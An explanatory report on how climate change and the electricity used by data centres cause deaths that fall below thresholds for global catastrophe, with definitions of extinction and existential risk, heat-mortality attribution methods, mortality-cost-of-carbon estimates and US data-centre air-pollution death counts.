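# Harms from climate change and large-scale computing that fall short of catastrophe, and how a focus on human extinction can mislead

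## Extinction, global catastrophe and harm below both

Climate change kills people through heat, hunger, disease and extreme weather. The power stations that supply large computing sites add to the warming, and many of them also pollute the air that people nearby breathe. The combined deaths may reach many millions over time, but this is still far below what researchers usually call a global catastrophe, and further below human extinction. Over the past two decades, a small academic field called existential risk studies has developed to study those larger disasters. Some of its best-known authors argue that lowering the chance of such a disaster should come before nearly every other way of helping people. People disagree about what that argument implies for harms that kill a great many people but that humanity would survive, partly because some of the terms they use sound interchangeable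 but have different meanings.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk, the narrowest of the terms, is the probability that humans die out. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the worst possible outcomes of climate change, ties this probability to a stated period. The period matters because a 1 per cent risk this century is far more alarming than a 1 per cent risk over the next ten thousand years.

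Existential risk covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The best-known later definitions are variations on this one. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom kept the same two outcomes but specified that the extinction must be "premature", and that the potential lost must be for "desirable future development". The loss of potential still has to be both permanent and drastic. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) quotes a shorter version from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

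The word "premature" lets Bostrom exclude the case where humanity dies out when the universe can no longer support it, having first achieved a good part of what it could. The definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than the human species because, in Bostrom's view, descendants who had changed too much to count as *Homo sapiens* might be a very good outcome. Extinction risk in the plain sense above is about human beings, so their replacement by such descendants could count as extinction without being an existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that location shouldn't matter either, so no existential catastrophe would have happened if people left an uninhabitable Earth for equally good settlements on other planets. The word "desirable" makes the definition partly moral, since somebody has to judge which futures are worth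 wanting.

All these versions define existential catastrophe in terms of potential, so one need not kill anyone. Bostrom (2013) listed four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically advanced future that is bad beyond repair, and a good advanced future that later falls to ruin. Writers don't always distinguish existential risk from extinction risk. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explains the difference and then uses the terms interchangeably. That is reasonable in a review that covers only extinction scenarios, but it causes problems when someone applies a conclusion about existential risk to extinction, or the reverse.

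### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, or does comparable damage, without necessarily causing extinction. There is no agreed threshold for how large the share must be. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set a low one. They count a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They deliberately left the range in between vague.

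Much of the later work uses a percentage instead, most often a tenth of humanity. Gizmodo quoted the definition used in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues: events that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population", or have a comparable impact. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) uses the same figure. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions looser definitions, which require an event to "kill or seriously harm" more than 10 per cent. Kemp and colleagues set two thresholds, 10 per cent for "decimation" and 25 per cent for global catastrophe, and both also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They describe the numbers as partly arbitrary, though humanity has lost 10 per cent of its population before and has never lost 25 per cent.

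With about 8.2 billion people alive, the thresholds work out as follows.

| Source | What counts | Deaths needed today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion of damage | 10 million |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About 10 per cent of humanity, or comparable impact | 820 million |
| Kemp and colleagues, "decimation" | 10 per cent, plus disruption of critical systems | 820 million |
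| Kemp and colleagues, global catastrophe | 25 per cent, plus disruption of critical systems | 2.05 billion |

So the two most common thresholds differ by a factor of 82, and well-known disasters fall between them. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population, according to estimates collected by ÓhÉigeartaigh. It is a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard but not by the 10 per cent one.

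A harm that kills 100 million people over a century would match the highest estimate of deaths in the 1918 pandemic. That is 1.2 per cent of the people now alive, about an eighth of the way to the 10 per cent line. (The true share is smaller, because many more than 8.2 billion people will be alive at some point in the century.) *Planetary Solvency* (2025), from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body for actuaries, classes more than 4 billion deaths as "extreme", more than 2 billion as "catastrophic", more than 800 million as "decimation" and more than 400 million as "severe". A toll of 100 million is "limited", the lowest label on the scale, which starts at 80 million. The IFoA stresses that these labels rank severity and do not forecast deaths, but a reader who saw only the word "limited" would have little idea that it could cover more deaths than the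 1918 pandemic caused.

In this report, sub-catastrophic harm means death and suffering below the threshold for a global catastrophe, however large in absolute numbers. The threshold is 10 per cent unless otherwise stated.

### Three test cases

The Black Death is the easiest of the three to classify. Estimates of its toll range from about a tenth of the people then alive to roughly one in six, the figure in a HuffPost article on the 2016 report. Bostrom and Cirkovic list it as a global catastrophe, and it also meets the 10 per cent threshold, though only narrowly on the low estimate. It was not an existential catastrophe, because the population recovered and civilization continued. A plague that killed one person in six today would kill almost 1.4 billion people, but it would not be an existential catastrophe either if the survivors rebuilt.

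A slow harm spread over decades is much harder to classify. Suppose that polluted air kills a million people a year for a hundred years. The combined toll is ten times the 2008 threshold, but each year's deaths, counted as a separate event, fall in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left vague. They noticed this problem when listing past catastrophes, including the famines in British India, and remark that the list's length depends on how one counts "various misfortunes and chronic conditions". The definition in *Climate Endgame* sets a window of "years or decades", so a toll that builds over a century without interrupting the food supply would arguably fail it at any size. But a pollutant that made a tenth of humanity gravely ill would meet the "seriously harm" variant, even if it killed relatively few.

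Most deaths of this kind are premature deaths, also called excess deaths, which researchers estimate come earlier than they would have without some exposure. If a city would have 10,000 deaths a year with clean air and has 10,200 with dirty air, the dirty air causes 200 premature deaths a year. Nobody can say which 200 people they were, because the estimate describes the population as a whole.

Statistical harms of this kind also fit badly into the grid that Bostrom used in 2002 to sort risks by scope (how many people face the risk) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them, from "endurable" to "terminal"). A harm that kills one person in 82 and barely touches the rest has no obvious place in the grid, since it is terminal for some and close to nothing for most. Bostrom noted that a globally endurable event can be terminal for many individuals, but its global label is still "endurable".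 In the same paper he gave moderate global warming that label and listed the build-up of air pollution among the hazards he thought too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. Six years later, Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that greenhouse gas emissions posed no significant globally catastrophic risk for the next several decades, and that the concern was about effects over many decades or even centuries. Their judgement was about the danger of a global catastrophe, so it can't be used to estimate how many people warming would kill in the meantime.

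The third case comes from Cremer and Kemp, critics of the field's dominant approach, who describe humans living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Nobody dies early, so this is neither extinction nor a global catastrophe, but it is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2013 definition. Bostrom calls it "plateauing", a form of permanent stagnation in which progress levels off far below technological maturity, the point where humanity's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. He argues that a mature civilisation could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, so never reaching maturity forfeits nearly all of that value. He rates such failures as comparable in seriousness to extinction, though he thinks plateauing looks less imminent given how fast technology now changes, and is less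 likely to persist over longer periods.

The cases show that these categories do not rank harms by number of deaths. The contented, static society is in the worst category even though it involves no deaths, while the polluted century, with 100 million deaths, may not be in any category.

### Expected value and the far future

Most writers in this debate use expected value to compare a harm that is certain with an unlikely disaster. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives, the same as saving 10,000 for certain.

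This arithmetic does not automatically favour extinction risk. A 1 per cent chance that everyone alive dies has an expected toll of 82 million deaths, which is less than the 100 million of the slow harm. At 2 per cent, extinction has the larger expected toll. Large present harms can therefore compete with small probabilities of extinction, as long as only people now alive count. The comparison may be quite different when choosing between projects, which depends on how much a given effort would reduce each toll.

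Smaller harms no longer compare with extinction once future people are counted. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. On this view, if humanity dies out, each happy life that never begins is a loss equal to the well-being it would have contained. The loss from extinction then includes the lives of everyone who would have followed, as well as those of the people it kills. Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the number of future lives is ten thousand trillion.

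Strong longtermism is the view that in the most important decisions today, effects on the far future matter most. This is a much stronger claim than the common belief that future generations matter to some degree, which philosophers and lawyers have discussed for decades under headings such as intergenerational justice. Supporters of strong longtermism usually argue from total utilitarianism, and it is an open question whether other moral theories also support it.

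### Two claims that need separate arguments

People in this debate often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that extinction would be uniquely bad, and that the extra deaths explain only a small part of why it would be worse than the deaths of nearly everyone. The second is that harms short of extinction deserve little attention.

The first compares outcomes, while the second is about where money and effort should go now and depends on three further premises. People would have to be able to lower the chance of extinction by a worthwhile amount for a given effort. Work on extinction would have to compete with work on lesser harms for the same resources, and those lesser harms would have to add little to the chance of extinction. Any of these premises could be false even if extinction is as bad as Bostrom thinks.

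Bostrom's own papers include passages that support each side of this distinction. In the 2002 paper, he calls moderate warming endurable but immediately warns that endurable does not mean acceptable or not very serious, which is the first claim without the second. A few paragraphs later, he describes the worst wars and epidemics in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they neither significantly changed the total of human happiness and suffering nor settled the fate of the species. In the 2013 paper, he goes further and warns against spending scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" when reducing existential risk would do vastly more expected good. This is close to the second claim, although he offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity and grants that there are other moral ends.

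Someone can also doubt the first claim and still put extinction near the top of the list, because it would kill 8.2 billion people who already exist. Bostrom and Cirkovic write that how much worse it would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends "very sensitively" on disputed questions about value, above all how much weight possible future people should get. No number of deaths from heat or soot can settle those questions, and even if they were settled in Bostrom's favour, a health ministry would still not know how much to spend on clean air.

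## How many people climate change kills without a global catastrophe

Doctors seldom record heat on death certificates. When someone with a weak heart dies on a hot afternoon, the doctor records a heart attack, so researchers can't simply count the people climate change has killed. They estimate how many more people die on hot days than on mild ones, and how much of that heat comes from human-caused warming. The newest worldwide estimate is about half a million deaths a year. Most projections of the total by 2100 are in the tens of millions, depending on how hot the planet gets and how well people can protect themselves.

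### From a hot day to a death toll

Researchers begin with a long record of daily deaths and temperatures in one place. A plot of deaths against temperature usually looks like a lopsided U, with deaths lowest at some mild temperature and higher on colder and hotter days. The temperature at the bottom of the U, where the risk of death is lowest, is called the minimum mortality temperature. It differs from place to place, so *Modelling the Spatially Varying Non-Linear Effects of Heat Exposure* (2025) estimates a separate one for each municipality.

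For any hotter day, the curve gives a relative risk (RR), which is the risk of dying that day divided by the risk at the minimum. If the RR is 1.25, a city where 100 people would die on a mild day has 125 deaths, and heat accounts for 25 of them, or 20 per cent. This share, (RR − 1)/RR, is called the attributable fraction. For each hot day in a year, researchers multiply that day's fraction by its deaths. They then add up the results and divide by the population to get a rate they can compare between places.

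Some people who die in a heatwave were so ill that they would have died within a week or two anyway (epidemiologists call this the harvesting effect), and cold often kills with a delay. Gasparrini and colleagues (2017) therefore estimated how each day's temperature affected deaths over the following 21 days. If a heatwave only brought deaths forward by a week, the drop in deaths afterwards would cancel the spike. Their study covers 23 countries with about 40 per cent of the world's people, and much later work relies on it. *Estimates of country level temperature-related mortality damage functions* (Bressler, Moore and colleagues, 2021) extends its results to nearly every other country.

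This calculation counts all deaths from heat, including some that would have occurred without climate change. To find how many are due to climate change, researchers repeat the calculation with the temperatures the world would have had without human-caused warming, and take the difference. A small shift in temperature can account for a large share of the deaths. For example, suppose a city has a minimum mortality temperature of 22 °C, and the risk rises by the same amount for each degree above that. If warming of 1.4 degrees turns a 23 °C day into a 24.4 °C day, the day is 2.4 degrees above the minimum instead of one degree, so warming causes 58 per cent of its heat deaths.

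Event attribution applies the same comparison to a single heatwave. Researchers use weather records and climate models to estimate how hot those days would have been in a cooler climate, then use the local mortality curve to estimate deaths at both sets of temperatures. If the curve gives 300 deaths for the real heatwave and 120 for the cooler version, warming accounts for 180. Because the 300 is estimated from past summers, researchers can publish within days without waiting for death registrations. But if the heatwave is hotter than any on record, they have to extend the curve beyond their data, and a city that has recently opened cooling centres may have fewer deaths than the curve predicts. It is also uncertain how hot the days would have been without warming.

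### The latest counts of heat deaths

The most prominent worldwide counts come from the Lancet Countdown, an international research group that tracks the effects of climate change on health. Its 2025 report put heat deaths at 546,000 a year in 2012–2021, up from 335,000 a year in the 1990s, according to Devex's *Experts warn of spike in heat deaths as countries backpedal on climate*. That is a rise of 63 per cent, but only about a quarter per person, because the world's population grew by roughly a third between the two periods. Some of the rise per person comes from ageing. *Global heat mortality data*, a comparison by the energy-access organisation SEforALL, finds that two other major research efforts produce estimates of a similar scale using different methods.

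The Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report* (2026) is the work of 146 experts, who want climate change declared a global health emergency. The group rebuilt its heat estimates for this edition. The Lancet Countdown's *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality* (2026) describes the new model, which uses death records from 129 countries to predict a temperature–mortality curve for every country, then combines the curves with yearly estimates of total deaths. It estimates that heat killed a record 710,000 people in 2023 and attributes 71.5 per cent of those deaths, about 508,000, to climate change.

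The figure of 546,000 is a ten-year average from the old model, while 710,000 is for a single record year from the new one, so the increase is not a trend. The estimated share of deaths due to warming is also much higher than in earlier work. Bressler and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that warming caused 37 per cent of warm-season heat deaths between 1991 and 2018. Some of the difference is real, since 2023 was much hotter than a typical year in that period, but the two estimates also cover different countries and use different models. The 71.5 per cent estimate is not precise to the decimal point.

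Heat also kills many people in rich countries. It killed about 62,000 people in Europe in 2024, according to an estimate in *New Lancet Europe report shows increase in heat‑attributable deaths* (2026), an announcement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. This figure covers all deaths from heat, including those that would have happened in a cooler climate.

At 508,000 deaths a year, climate change would take about 1,600 years to kill 820 million people, a tenth of the world's population. The annual toll will probably change, and there are arguments for both a lower and a higher figure.

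### Fewer deaths from cold

Warming also makes winters milder, and by most estimates cold now kills more people than heat does. Critics therefore object that heat-death figures are incomplete. This is true of the Lancet Countdown's figures, which cover only heat and don't subtract the deaths that milder winters prevent. They are estimates of how many people extra heat kills and don't show the net effect of warming on deaths.

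In the Gasparrini study, heat deaths rise and cold deaths fall in all 23 countries, and in most of them the rise is larger. Bressler and colleagues extended these estimates of heat and cold deaths to the world and also found a net increase, though the effects vary widely between countries. Under very high emissions, with warming reaching 4.3 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, they project that Iceland's death rate will fall by 1.6 per cent by the end of the century (with a 95 per cent range from a fall of 4.3 per cent to a rise of 1.0), while Niger's will rise by 25.5 per cent (6.5 to 44.5).

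It matters less how many people cold kills today than how many of those deaths further warming can prevent, and their equation for cold implies that the savings run out. Take a country whose coldest month averages 0 °C. One degree of further warming lowers its death rate by about 1.2 per cent, two degrees by 2.1 per cent and three degrees by 2.5 per cent, and a fourth degree adds almost nothing. The heat side shows no such levelling off worth mentioning, so the net curve bends upward. (The paper's text attributes the bend partly to heat deaths that accelerate with warming, but the fitted coefficient in its own table is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

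The objection that warming also prevents deaths from cold is a serious one at low levels of warming, and some cold countries may have fewer deaths overall. The objection gets weaker with each further degree, and it hardly applies to Niger, where few people die of cold.

### Growing richer in a hotter world

People with air conditioning, good hospitals and indoor jobs survive heat better. If poor countries grow richer, projections based on the past relationship between heat and deaths will overstate future deaths. The Lancet Countdown holds this relationship fixed over time and acknowledges that this may lead to overestimates.

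Bressler and colleagues measured how much income helps. Their equation for heat deaths is

increase in the death rate (%) = −0.532T − 0.0629T² + 0.525TH − 0.0409TH ln(G)

where T is the further warming in degrees, H is the average temperature of the country's hottest month and G is income per person in dollars. For a country with H at 30 °C and two degrees of further warming, an income of $2,000 gives an increase of 11.5 per cent. An income of $50,000 gives 3.6 per cent. Money removes about two thirds of the harm in this example, though the income effect is itself uncertain, with a standard error more than half its size.

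Worldwide the effect is smaller, because incomes don't rise 25-fold everywhere. On the very high path, expected income growth cuts the increase in the global death rate near the end of the century from 6.2 per cent to 4.2 (1.8 to 6.7). On a lower path, which reaches 2.2 °C, it cuts the increase from 1.8 per cent to 1.1 (0.4 to 1.9). The model leaves out other kinds of protection, such as heat alerts and better-prepared hospitals, which could lower these numbers further.

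A 2022 study by Tamma Carleton and colleagues also counted the cost of adaptation. *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, a summary by the Climate Impact Lab, the research group behind the study, gives the results for a future in which emissions keep growing fast. Warming would cause 104 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 without adaptation, and 73 with the adaptation that past behaviour suggests. The researchers put the cost of adapting at the equivalent of another 11 deaths per 100,000, which brings their estimate of the full burden to 84. A count of deaths alone would miss about an eighth of that burden.

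People in poor countries lack the income that helps protect others from dangerous temperatures. The Climate Impact Lab (2026) compares Djibouti with Kuwait, which is richer but has a similar climate. It projects that by 2050 Djibouti will have an additional 55 temperature-related deaths a year per 100,000 people, about as many as HIV/AIDS causes there now, and Kuwait will have an additional 25. Economic growth might eventually close that gap, but many people will die before it does.

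### What one more tonne does

The estimates so far cover all warming together. A company or a government deciding whether to build something needs to know what its own emissions add. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, an earlier paper by the lead author of the country-level study, introduced a measure for this. The mortality cost of carbon is the expected number of excess deaths worldwide, from 2020 to 2100, caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. The calculation has four steps:

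1. Fit a curve that links global warming to the death rate. Bressler surveyed 100 studies and kept three that came close enough to meeting five criteria, which included worldwide results and an allowance for adaptation, and gave each a third of the weight. The curve has the form δ(T) = β₁T + β₂T², where T is warming above pre-industrial temperatures. At 4.1 °C, the death rate is 3.8 per cent higher.
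2. Choose a path for the world's emissions. Bressler used the baseline of DICE-2016, a model of the economy and climate that the economist William Nordhaus created. On this path warming reaches 4.1 °C by 2100.
3. Add one tonne in 2020 and work out how much warmer it makes every later year. The amounts are minute, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.
4. For each year, multiply that extra warmth by the steepness of the curve at that year's temperature, and by the number of people who would have died that year anyway. Then add up the years.

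In symbols, the last step is MCC = Σ δ′(Tₜ) × (∂Tₜ/∂E₂₀₂₀) × Lₜdₜ, where L is the population, d is the death rate, E₂₀₂₀ is emissions in 2020 and the sum runs from 2020 to 2100.

The estimate is 0.000226 expected deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide, or one for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about what 3.5 average Americans emit over their lifetimes. A year's emissions from an average American coal plant cause about 904 deaths by 2100, whether the electricity goes to homes or data centres. Most of these deaths come late in the century. Of the 226 deaths from a million tonnes, five fall in 2046–2050 and 40 in 2096–2100, because by then the world is hot enough that each further bit of warming kills more people.

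The range around this number is very wide. Bressler's low and high estimates are −1.71 and 6.78 deaths per 10,000 tonnes, which correspond to values below the 10th and above the 90th percentile. A negative value means that an extra tonne would save lives because the gains from milder winters and adaptation would outweigh deaths from heat. The three underlying studies do not rule that out, although their central estimates all show a net increase in deaths. Excluding the one study that counts only heat deaths, and so might bias the result upward, raised Bressler's central figure slightly, to 2.38.

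The result depends just as much on everyone else's emissions. If the world cuts emissions enough to hold warming to 2.4 °C, the same 10,000 tonnes cause 1.07 deaths, less than half as many.

Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*, applied this reasoning to the climate pledges of 3,084 companies. They used a scenario based on current policies and mortality curves derived from the country-level work of Bressler and colleagues. If every company kept its pledge, about 4.4 million fewer people would die from heat by 2100, after accounting for changes in deaths from cold, than if the companies held emissions at their 2023 level. More than 92 per cent of the companies would save at least one life. The total may be too high, because a power company and its customers can both report the emissions from the same electricity, and many companies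 have already missed their targets. But it leaves out deaths from storms and droughts, and all deaths after 2100.

### Putting a price on those deaths

Governments more often use the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Several countries and American states use it to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. Deaths used to play little part in it. Bressler found that they made up less than 5 per cent of the damage in the DICE-2016 model, and that counting them properly raised the social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 from $37 to $258 (with a range from −$69 to $545). The optimal policy in the model also changed, from slow cuts beginning in 2050 to full decarbonisation by 2050.

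Calculating the social cost of carbon requires choosing a value for a year of life. Bressler's central figure uses four times average yearly consumption per person. The social cost is $135 at one times consumption and $789 at 16 times. The calculation also requires a discount rate, which makes a death in 2090 count for less than a death today. The main advantage of the mortality cost of carbon is that it requires neither choice.

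The estimated cost of these deaths also depends heavily on how much each person's life is valued. An early version of the Carleton study valued years of life according to the income of the region where people lost them, and put the cost of the deaths from one tonne at $38.10. Giving every life the same value raised this to $149. Both calculations used the same projected deaths, but most of the damage in the second fell on poor people, whose years of life the first had valued less.

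### 83 million deaths and the 10 per cent line

Bressler projects 83 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2100 on the 4.1 °C path. In the last years of the century, climate change would kill about 4.6 million people a year, more than the 3.4 million a year killed by outdoor air pollution according to 2017 estimates.

Eighty-three million deaths would be 1 per cent of the people now alive, or a tenth of the 820 million needed to reach the 10 per cent threshold. That is more than eight times the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic counted as a global catastrophe, but barely enough to register on the IFoA's scale, where it counts as a "limited" impact. The high estimate of deaths per tonne is three times the central one. Tripling the total as well, which gives only a rough guide, would bring it to about 250 million, less than a third of the threshold.

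The world is probably not on that path. Most projections based on current policies put warming between 2.5 and 3 °C by 2100. Deaths on Bressler's curve are much lower at this level of warming, with a total of only 9 million at 2.4 °C. A straight line between the two totals would give 13 million deaths at 2.5 °C and 35 million at 3 °C, but the model's actual values are probably lower because the curve gets steeper as warming increases.

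But other estimates fall much less steeply. In a country-level paper, Bressler and colleagues project 580,000 additional deaths in 2050 on the path that reaches 2.2 °C, after allowing for rising incomes. Bressler's own curve gives only about 100,000 deaths a year below 2 °C. If the yearly toll on the 2.2 °C path grew steadily from zero in 2010, through 580,000 in 2050, to the roughly 1.3 million that the country-level estimate implies for 2090, it would total a little over 60 million by 2100. So two papers from the same year, with the same lead author, differ about sevenfold on how many people moderate warming would kill. The country-level paper relies on the Gasparrini study alone, while Bressler averaged it with two others.

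The table compares the yearly death tolls near the end of the century. Where a source gives only a rate, the last column assumes 121 million deaths a year from all causes, which Bressler's figures imply, or a population of 10 billion.

| Source | Path | Effect near 2100 | Deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bressler | 4.1 °C | Death rate up 3.8 per cent | 4.6 million |
| Bressler and colleagues | 4.3 °C, with rising incomes | Death rate up 4.2 per cent | About 5.1 million |
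| Climate Impact Lab | High emissions, after adaptation | 73 per 100,000 people | About 7.3 million |
| Bressler and colleagues | 2.2 °C, with rising incomes | Death rate up 1.1 per cent | About 1.3 million |
| Climate Impact Lab | Moderate emissions | About 13 per 100,000, including the cost of adapting | About 1.3 million |

The last row follows from the Climate Impact Lab's finding that moderate emissions cut the mortality costs of warming by about 84 per cent. It agrees with the row above partly by chance, since the two rows measure slightly different things. The last row still suggests that Bressler's 9 million is on the low side for moderate warming. For current policies, a total in the tens of millions seems the most defensible estimate, and the evidence doesn't allow much more precision.

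### Could the deaths outside these models reach the threshold?

All these projections cover deaths from temperature. Bressler left out infectious disease, war, food shortages and floods because few studies project them well enough to use. For the total to reach 820 million deaths on the 4.1 °C path, these causes would have to kill almost 740 million people, nine times as many as heat.

The World Health Organization (WHO) projects that climate change will cause about 65,000 deaths from diarrhoea, malaria and dengue in 2050, a ninth of the deaths that Bressler and colleagues project from temperature that year. The WHO researchers expect the toll to be higher in 2030, at about 108,000, and then to fall as rising incomes make these diseases rarer.

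Deaths from hunger and violence are much harder to estimate. Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, included them and estimated that 2 °C of warming would cause roughly a billion premature deaths over one or two centuries, with a likely range of 300 million to 3 billion. A billion would pass the 10 per cent line. But this estimate is an order-of-magnitude judgement that draws on many fields, not a calculation from data on how deaths respond to temperature, so it deserves less weight than the other projections. It does show how much the total depends on causes that nobody has modelled well. Whether extreme warming could bring about famine or social collapse on that scale is a separate question from how many people heat kills.

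Parncutt's estimate amounts to one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is close to Bressler's 4,434, but the two estimates don't confirm each other because they measure different things. Parncutt's is an average over all the carbon it takes to warm the world by 2 °C, while Bressler's is the effect of one extra tonne in a world on its way to 4.1 °C. Multiplying Bressler's rate by all the carbon in Parncutt's budget would give about 830 million deaths, ten times Bressler's own total and just above the threshold for a global catastrophe. That calculation is invalid because an extra tonne causes more deaths at higher temperatures, and most of the carbon in the budget does its warming at lower ones. A tonne emitted in 2090 also has only ten years to cause deaths before the count stops, compared with 80 years for a tonne emitted in 2020.

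### Air pollution is a separate count

The Lancet Countdown's *2025 report* (2025) warned of "millions dying needlessly each year" because of dependence on fossil fuels, rising emissions and failure to adapt. Heat accounts for only about half a million deaths a year, so most of those deaths must have other causes, chiefly air pollution. Burning coal releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet for centuries. It also releases fine particles that damage the heart and lungs of people who breathe them now, and these particles would kill people even if carbon dioxide had no effect on the climate.

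Neither Bressler nor Baldassare and colleagues include these deaths. They should count in a decision about whether to close a coal plant, since closing it prevents both kinds of death, but not in an estimate of how many people warming kills. According to the Lancet Countdown's *Data Explorer* (2026), smoke from solid fuels in the home, much of it from wood and other biomass rather than fossil fuels, killed 2.0 million people in 65 countries in 2023, down from 2.4 million in 2016. It would be wrong to add that number to the heat deaths and call the sum the toll of climate change.

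### Harm to people who survive

Most people harmed by climate change do not die of it. The Lancet Countdown estimates that the world lost 573 billion potential hours of work to heat in 2025, 35 per cent more than the yearly average for 2006–15. That equals a year's work for about 287 million people, at 2,000 hours each. A farm labourer without savings may have less to eat if it is too hot to work for a week.

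Extreme drought affected more than half of the world's land for at least a month in the same year. Drought and heat reduce harvests, and a child who goes hungry may survive with lasting damage to growth and learning, which counts of excess deaths don't include. Displacement is even harder to attribute to climate change, because a family that leaves a failing farm may have had several reasons to go and might have left a few years later anyway. Hsu points out in *A Breathtaking Gap in the Social Cost of Carbon* that most estimates of the health damage from a tonne of carbon concentrate on deaths and leave out non-fatal illness.

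The harm falls mainly on people in hot, poor countries. Within any country, older adults, women and people with existing illnesses are more vulnerable to heat. Those who suffer most have usually done little to cause the warming. Bressler estimates that the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, or of 146 Nigerians, cause one death.

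## What the electricity used by computing does to health and climate

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and operate AI systems. Worldwide, they needed about 460 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 460 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity generation in 2024, which released about 182 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates cited in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*. That is about half a per cent of the carbon dioxide from the world's energy use. The IEA relied mainly on commercial data about equipment shipments, which outsiders can't easily check.

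About 45 per cent of this computing takes place in the United States. Air pollution from the power plants that supply American data centres causes roughly 400 to 650 premature deaths a year. The carbon dioxide those plants release in one year may cause about 14,000 more deaths by 2100, but that estimate is much less certain.

### From a power plant to a premature death

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so when a data centre draws more power, some power plant has to produce more. Gas plants release nitrogen oxides, and coal plants release more of them, along with sulphur dioxide. Over hours and days these gases react in the air, often with ammonia, to form particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, known as PM2.5. These particles can cause heart attacks, strokes and lung disease in people hundreds of miles from the plant. Nitrogen oxides also help form ground-level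 ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

Emissions from generating electricity depend heavily on the fuel. According to emission factors compiled in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026), an older type of coal plant without pollution controls releases about 13 times as much nitrogen oxide and 2.3 times as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a gas plant. Gas plants release almost no sulphur dioxide.

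The last step is to turn extra pollution into deaths. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, uses a standard formula for each county and age group:

deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM))

Here ΔPM is the increase in PM2.5, in micrograms per cubic metre of air, and β measures how steeply the risk of death rises with it. Researchers estimate β by following large groups of adults for many years and comparing death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses two values of β in its screening model, 0.00639 and 0.01133. In a state with 100,000 deaths a year, a PM2.5 increase of 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre would cause 32 extra deaths a year under the lower value and 57 under the higher one.

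Nobody in that state would notice the change, since the legal limit for the yearly average is 9 micrograms. The total includes the deaths because the EPA assumes that PM2.5 has no safe level, so even a tiny increase in risk leads to some deaths when millions of people are exposed. If very low concentrations were harmless, the estimates for places with clean air would be too high.

### Which power plants to count

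Electricity from different plants mixes on the grid, so nobody can trace it from one plant to one data centre. Researchers assign emissions in two main ways. In the average method, they assume a data centre uses the same mix of plants as everyone else in its region. In the marginal method, they estimate which plants generate more electricity because the data centre is there.

Suppose a region gets half its power from nuclear plants, which already run at full output, and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The average method assigns a new data centre 200 grams per kilowatt-hour. But gas plants supply all the extra power, so the marginal figure is 400 grams. In a region that gets much of its power from coal but meets new demand with gas, the marginal figure could be lower than the average.

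The average method suits a national inventory, because the shares of all users add up to the total, but it is the wrong method for deciding whether or where to build. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, used averages but recommend marginal methods for those decisions. Marginal estimates are harder to make, and they can depend on the period considered. This year an existing gas plant may run for more hours, while over a decade steady demand from data centres may lead a utility to build a new plant or keep an old coal plant open.

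### Several hundred deaths a year

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, applied the marginal method to all the power that American data centres took from the grid in 2023. They simulated the hourly output of the country's more than 10,000 generators and the flow of power between regions, then used a second model to track the extra pollution through the atmosphere. Yearly average PM2.5 rose by 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms, with local peaks of about 0.2. They estimate that these particles caused 513 premature deaths (95 per cent range 469 to 557) and ozone another 137 (90 to 183), for a total of 650.

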